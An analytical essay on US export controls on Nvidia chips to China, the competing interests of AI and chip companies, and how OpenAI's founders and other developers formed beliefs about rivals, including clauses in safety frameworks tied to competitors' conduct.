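American technology companies mostly agree that their country must stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether to sell China advanced chips. Nvidia and Anthropic have each reached the conclusion that suits their business. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wants to sell them, while Anthropic, which needs such chips to train its models, wants the government to prevent the sales.

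### How the rules changed

In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the Trump administration blocked H20 sales in 2025, then allowed them again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president.

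In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Until then, officials' policy had been to refuse such licences by default. From 15 January 2026 they considered each application separately, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Exporters had to certify that there were enough chips for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against misuse by remote customers.

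The Chinese government then held up the sales. In May, Trump said that China had not approved purchases because "they want to develop their own", the Miami Herald reported. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under Chinese import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

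In November the United States tightened the rules again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Most shipments of these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence. That week Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200's family of chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in a quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

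Licensed sales remain legal. A House committee released records showing that officials had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that exporters asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that it is unclear how many arrived.

### Positions and interests

Huang set out his principles in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reports his remarks about Chinese chips. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) describes Anthropic's current policy, and Transformer reports Anthropic's warning about China and the positions of David Sacks and the main trade association. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts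 in AI race against China* reports OpenAI's proposal and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's first remark, and ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports his second. Senator Tim Scott's words come from Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

| Speaker | On China | Policy favoured | Stake in the policy |
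|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (Jensen Huang) | Has all the chips it needs, and its chipmaker Huawei is flourishing without Nvidia's competition | Build the world's AI on American technology, including through licensed sales to China | Sells the chips |
| Anthropic (Dario Amodei) | "Could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment | Competes with Chinese AI companies and needs scarce chips itself |
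| OpenAI | Might build "autocratic" AI that prevails (2025), but could join in governing AI (2026) | Faster American data-centre construction, and later a global system of governance | Sells AI models, not chips, and wants more data centres |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Position on policy only | No tightening of controls | Represents Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others with large foreign markets |
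| David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | Will build its own chips if cut off | Let Chinese AI run on American chips | Was promoting the administration's plan to spread American technology |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Will discuss AI safety because America leads | No further limits on older Nvidia chips | His department helped write the November rule |
| Senator Tim Scott | Is a rival in a race that one side will win | Keep all advanced chips out | Chairs the committee examining the controls |

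None of the companies favours a policy that would obviously cost it money. As with the American armed services and the missile gap, this is a reason to suspect motivated bias, but not proof of it.

Nvidia has more at stake than its direct sales to China. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Direct sales of licensed chips would have brought in less than $10 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expected unmet demand for newer chips to make up the loss. If she is right, losing Chinese customers will cost Nvidia little while chips are scarce, and its main concern should be who controls the market later. Huang said that Nvidia once had 95 per cent of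 the Chinese market, according to Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025).

### Bias, expertise or salesmanship

Huang's answers to several different questions all favour selling chips to China. He has said that China does not need Nvidia's chips to build its military, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*, and that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". He was also once certain that nobody was smuggling the chips into China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). A careful observer could easily believe some of these claims and not others. Jervis saw such agreement among separate beliefs as a sign of bias.

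Two of Huang's arguments are also hard to reconcile. If China already has all the chips it needs, selling it more should bring America little influence. He could reply that an army needs far fewer chips than a whole AI industry. That is plausible, but it implies China's AI industry is still short of chips, and supporters of controls want that shortage to continue.

Amodei's position is also right only if powerful AI is coming fairly soon, a shortage of chips is what holds China back, Chinese factories can't replace those chips in time, and officials can stop most smuggling. An executive who competes with Chinese companies has some reason to find each of these claims convincing.

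Huang sounded less certain when Congress questioned him. In nearly 12 hours with House lawmakers on 1 December, he largely said "I do not recall" or "I don't know". Two days later he told senators that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify his sales. But a witness has legal reasons to sound less sure than a salesman, so the change does not show what he believed earlier.

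In his statement, Huang said Nvidia had never, as far as he was aware, supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. This could be sincere and still reflect a bias. A company that loses a sale whenever it discovers a smuggler has a reason to stop checking early, much as people in the saliva experiment accepted good news quickly. The less Nvidia suspects its customers, the easier it is for Huang to say this honestly. Huang said he had been devoted to engineering and until recently had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

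Different expertise could explain some of the disagreement, even if neither company is biased. Nvidia knows how developers choose chips and how good its competitors are, while Anthropic knows how much computing power it takes to train a leading model. Each may give the most weight to what it understands best. But neither company learns much from its business about what the Chinese army would do with more chips.

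People may also choose companies whose views they already share. Transformer notes that the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because its rapid progress alarmed them. Their belief that AI would be powerful and dangerous therefore came before Anthropic had any revenue to protect. Commercial interest is unlikely to have created that belief, but it could still have influenced their later views about Huawei or smuggling.

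There is also some evidence that companies adjust what they say to what politicians will accept. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plans in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World. By September, business leaders were openly arguing for wider sales of American technology. Chipmakers wanted customers in both months, but the government was more receptive by September. The earlier silence may have been less sincere than the later advocacy, since some executives probably thought all along that the controls were a mistake.

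#### Arguing against interest

Few companies, if any, in this dispute clearly argued for a policy that would reduce their own revenue. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, a maker of advanced AI chips, came closest in September 2025 when she said that the most advanced chips "should be export controlled". She was accepting a limit on AMD's own sales, but that limit already existed, and she also urged companies not to miss the chance to spread American technology abroad. Huang made a similar concession in December, when he said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

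Nvidia's decision to stop selling the H200 in China is weaker evidence than it looks. Nvidia gave up a business worth billions of dollars, but it did so just after the government announced the new rule and while Congress was investigating the company. According to Technopolis News, China had already been refusing most deliveries.

The US government also had a financial interest in the sales, but its 25 per cent share of $2.4 billion would have been $600 million, which is trivial in the federal budget. Officials had a larger political interest in making the president's policy work. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The administration nonetheless tightened the rules on remote access in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS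 Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the existing limits on shipments.

### Whether China wants the chips

Supporters of sales often say China can manage without American chips, while supporters of controls say it is desperate for them. At a House hearing in April 2026, chairman John Moolenaar asked why China was "so desperate to acquire U.S.-designed chips" and cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case. Each side can find evidence for its view because both treat China as a single buyer.

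The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry, which needs customers, so it has reason to keep Nvidia out. But Chinese AI companies want the best chips they can get. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The government could therefore turn away H200s even as companies obtain better chips through other countries.

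One argument for selling AI chips to China is that the sales would make it dependent on American technology. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. This angered Chinese officials, who associate foreign-imposed addiction with the opium trade of the nineteenth century, and they told developers not to buy the H20 chip. Lutnick was trying to justify the sales to Americans and seems to have forgotten that Chinese officials would hear him too. His remark gave them a good reason to avoid depending on American chips.

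### Measuring the gap

How dangerous the sales are depends partly on how far Chinese AI is behind American AI, and three measurements from 2026 differ considerably. In May, Axios reported that the Commerce Department had found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to be about eight months behind the best American models. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American models.

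These figures measure different things, so together they do not establish that China closed more than half the gap in seven months. The Commerce Department assessed one DeepSeek model, while Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which another Chinese company released a week after Epoch's report. Epoch looked only at cybersecurity, while Raschka used scores from a range of tests. Epoch and Raschka also compared downloadable models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. All these comparisons cover only released models, so they would miss a stronger model that a company was keeping to itself.

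The gap also depends on whether one counts points or months. The scores below are invented.

| | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Time since an American model first matched the Chinese score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 97 | 95 | 2 | 8 months |
| Hard test | 60 | 40 | 20 | 3 months |

Models score close to the maximum on the easy test, so eight months of progress adds only two points. Scores on the hard test are rising quickly, so a 20-point gap represents just three months. Someone could therefore accurately cite two points or three months to make the gap look small, or 20 points or eight months to make it look large.

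Two measures of the American lead in AI gave different impressions in April 2026. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) cites a Stanford University study that found the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead of its Chinese counterpart. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told Moolenaar's committee that people generally considered China about seven months behind. The article treats the 2.7 per cent figure as a sign that China has nearly caught up, but a model 2.7 per cent ahead could also be seven months ahead.

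Agreeing on the size of the gap would not settle the policy. A supporter of controls can read an eight-month gap as evidence that the controls are working, and a three-month gap as a reason to tighten them. A supporter of sales can read eight months as enough of a lead to make selling safe, and three months as evidence that the controls have failed. Either could show that a measurement had influenced their view only if they had said beforehand what size of gap would change their mind.

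The effect of the controls depends on how large the gap would be without them. If Chinese companies are eight months behind now, the controls add six months if unlimited American chips would cut the gap to two months, but only one month if the chips would cut it to seven. None of the three measurements can show which case is closer to the truth.

### The surprise over DeepSeek

Some Americans had underestimated Chinese AI. In November 2024 the US-China commission still put American models ahead. Two months later DeepSeek released R1, which was roughly competitive with OpenAI's models and much more efficient. According to the Stanford study, R1 had equalled the most advanced American AI by February 2025.

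The low estimate was convenient for several groups. Officials who had imposed the controls could believe that the controls were working. American AI companies raising billions of dollars could tell investors that only a company with an enormous number of chips could compete. Nvidia's shareholders also benefited from that belief, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value after R1 appeared. The fall suggests that R1 surprised investors with a lot of money at stake, although they may have been reacting to how few chips it seemed to need rather than to its Chinese origin.

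The estimate may still have been an honest mistake. The United States did have more computing power, and chips are easier to count than good engineering ideas. Companies fighting regulation did not share this low opinion of China, and had warned for years that it might take the lead, because that view suited them. R1 made their warnings seem more credible, but most had offered little evidence about what Chinese laboratories could do.

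After the surprise, people interpreted R1 to fit what they already believed. Sacks said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which in his view had "hamstrung American AI companies". The House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had evaded the controls by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. That explanation suited supporters of the controls because it implied that the policy needed better enforcement and that Chinese engineers were less impressive than they seemed. It may also be at least partly true, given what Huang has since admitted about smuggling.

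Phenomenal World argues that R1 discredits the controls because DeepSeek either did not need restricted chips to build it or obtained them despite the controls. But controls can slow a company down without stopping it. DeepSeek might have released R1 months earlier, or built a better model, if it could have bought as many chips as it wanted.

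## What AI companies believe about each other

AI companies also have to guess at each other's intentions, and OpenAI exists because of one such guess. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", two years before he began telling officials that China had such a project. That December, he and Musk launched OpenAI as a non-profit with several others. Musk later sued Altman and the company, and the case made many of the founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

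### The founders and DeepMind

The founders mainly feared DeepMind, a laboratory Google had bought in 2014, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Digitpatrox, Greg Brockman testified in 2026 that the first thing he recalled Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

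They had good evidence of what Google could do. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher whom OpenAI had hired from Google, estimated that Google's other AI laboratory had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the top universities.

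The founders had much weaker evidence about Hassabis's intentions. Musk's phrase about "one mind" had some basis. According to *Book review*, a discussion of a recent biography of Hassabis, he hoped to manage the risks of AI by gathering the best developers in a single team. Such a team could have gained enormous power. But Altman's own plan was similar. In June 2015, he proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use it in unclear cases. The founders regarded their own committee as a safeguard and Hassabis's team as a threat.

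Musk's other main evidence was a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalls Page saying it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity, so long as AI survived. This is only Musk's account, and it concerns Page rather than Hassabis. *The control key* (2023) recounts that Hassabis himself told Musk in 2012 to add AI to his list of threats to civilisation. OpenAI was also hiring Google's researchers, which may have made it convenient to think badly of Google, much as players in the corruption game thought worse of partners they could take more from.

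In 2016 Musk also wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes him telling his former colleagues almost three years later to "always overestimate competitors". This may be a sensible rule for planning, but someone who forms beliefs by it will think rivals are closer to success than they are.

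OpenAI's leaders justified a good deal of spending by their fear of DeepMind. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, urged him to find some way to "slow Demis down", but Musk doubted that he could.

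The fear also supported plans that suited Musk. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" relative to Google, and the next day he endorsed Karpathy's suggestion of attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Karpathy saw no other way to raise money on Google's scale within a decade, but Microsoft's later investment showed that he was too pessimistic. Musk may still have believed what he said. In December 2018, ten months after he left, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. By then he was no longer promoting a merger, although he was pursuing AI at Tesla.

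Even these private emails may not show what Altman and Brockman believed, because they were writing to Musk, their main funder, who they knew was afraid of Hassabis. Brockman once described the Partnership on AI, an industry body for cooperation, as something Hassabis had created "to steal OpenAI's thunder". He may have believed this, or he may have written it to please Musk. The remark does not appear in the version of the email that OpenAI itself published.

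### The founders' suspicion of Musk

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought building AGI would take billions of dollars. That July, Musk forwarded an article about China's national AI plan as perhaps "another reason to change course", and Brockman agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive.

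On 20 September Sutskever wrote to Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". All three men worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman therefore thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator.

They had better evidence about Musk than any of them had about Hassabis, because they had watched him negotiate. He insisted on becoming chief executive while saying he hated the job. But a week earlier he had written that his control would fade quickly, and that he would eventually have about 25 per cent of the influence on a large board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman later testified that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman also recalled Musk saying that control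 should perhaps pass to his children when he died, though as a defendant Altman had a reason to remember Musk's worst moments.

In the September email, Brockman and Sutskever also admitted to motivated reasoning as it was happening, which is rare. They wrote that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk about control. The promise of wealth led them to underestimate a threat, and they noticed only when they were about to commit themselves.

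Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after Sutskever sent the email. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. At the trial in 2026, he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, but Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged xAI is for-profit. The jury ruled against him in May because he had sued too late, according to a statement from Microsoft in Fortune (2026), so the verdict does not settle whose suspicions were right.

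### "It's going to happen anyway"

AI companies still argue, as Altman did in his first email, that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one company does, so the more careful developers should be at the front. Anthropic justifies its work in much the same way. The argument combines a factual claim about rivals with a flattering claim about the company making it.

The factual claim was strong in 2015. Google already had the money, the chips and much of the talent, and Altman and Musk could not have stopped DeepMind by staying out. Ideas also spread quickly. Karpathy observed in 2018 that a competitor could reproduce any published advance almost immediately. In 2026 OpenAI warned that the risks would not stay within a few leading laboratories.

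However, a company that says somebody will build AGI "anyway" leaves out the effect of its own decision. The review of Hassabis's biography says that people who believed in a single team saw OpenAI's founding as the Fall, and that Hassabis thought Musk had listened to DeepMind's plans in confidence and then double-crossed him. Distrust of Google led to OpenAI, and disagreements within OpenAI contributed to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company made it more likely that somebody would build AGI soon. The review also blames the egos of the people involved, so the single team might have failed regardless.

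A company can be right that it is more careful than its rival and still do harm by entering the race. For example, its AI might carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and its only rival's 20 per cent. If the company stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20 per cent. If it enters with an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both developers hurry and adds six percentage points to each risk, the average is 21 per cent, which is worse than if the company had stayed out. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses the argument needs to estimate how much their own entry speeds up the race.

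The best evidence for the flattering claim is what people were willing to give up. Brockman and Sutskever risked losing their largest donor when they objected to his terms, and offered to surrender their own shares and control. In 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and described this as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that cared only about winning would be less likely to do this, although it might pause to protect its reputation.

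The belief that one's own company is in the right is also convenient. On OpenAI's first day, Musk told the staff that they had right on their side. In January 2018, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's "biggest tool" in an email largely about fundraising and hiring. He may well have meant what he said about safety, but people have little reason to question a belief that brings them donors and recruits.

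The same email said OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That forecast was wrong, since in September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described rigorous safety arguments for its training runs as an "aspirational north star". Several companies also believe they are more careful than the rest, and at most one of them can be right.

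### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their expectations of rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for dangerous abilities in its models. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since revised, had a similar provision.

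There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second company may prevent little harm by locking up its own equally capable model, and may lose customers to the less careful firm. The promise to acknowledge any change would let outsiders object.

But OpenAI judges whether the conditions hold, and it has something to gain from a low opinion of its rivals because safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI can test whether a competitor's released model refuses dangerous requests, but it cannot easily see how the competitor monitors users or protects the model from theft, which leaves more room for a convenient guess.

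If OpenAI underestimates a rival's safeguards, it could become the less careful company without its staff realising it. On a scale from 0 to 10, for example, OpenAI's safeguards might be at 8 when it comes to believe that a rival has released a dangerous system with safeguards at 4. OpenAI might then drop to 5 and think it is still the more protective of the two. If the rival is really at 7, OpenAI would now have the weaker safeguards. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's release as a reason to relax its own rules.

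Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

In May 2026 OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it said it was rewriting the framework, but on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it to a new model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The rewrite could keep, tighten or drop the clause about rivals.

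Altman and Brockman have since called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, while maintaining that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. Each company would then know what its competitors had to do and would depend less on private guesses. The proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how to pass the checks, and a company could still suspect its rivals of cheating.

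### What companies can see of each other

In some ways companies can judge each other more easily than governments can. Staff move between them and take knowledge with them. In 2017, for example, Sutskever had heard that jobs at Google's other laboratory were using up DeepMind's share of computing power. Competitors can buy access to each other's products and test them, and outside evaluators see some models before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists partly because laws in California and the European Union require leading developers to document how they manage severe risks. Courts can also force companies to produce private emails within a few years, while historians of the missile gap waited decades for the estimates.

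Unreleased models are much harder to judge. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Competitors learned this because OpenAI chose to tell them. Outsiders may not even agree on who works on safety inside a company. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

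Motives can stay hidden even from close colleagues, who have far more evidence than a rival company does. In the email in which they accused Musk of wanting absolute control, Brockman and Sutskever also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They had worked with him for almost two years, but said they could not fully trust his judgment because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing.

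No published study appears to compare what AI developers believe about their rivals with what those rivals were doing. The OpenAI emails come from a few people at one company, and the beliefs in them were more often convenient for the writers than clearly false. In a better test, researchers would ask employees of several companies to predict things that later become public, such as when a rival will release its next model, how that model will do in independent safety tests and whether the rival will keep a stated commitment. They could put the same questions to forecasters with no stake in the answers. If employees consistently expected worse conduct from rivals than the forecasters did, and worse than what happened, that would be direct evidence of bias. Researchers could also question people before and after they change employers, although some will have moved because their opinion of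 the two companies had already changed.
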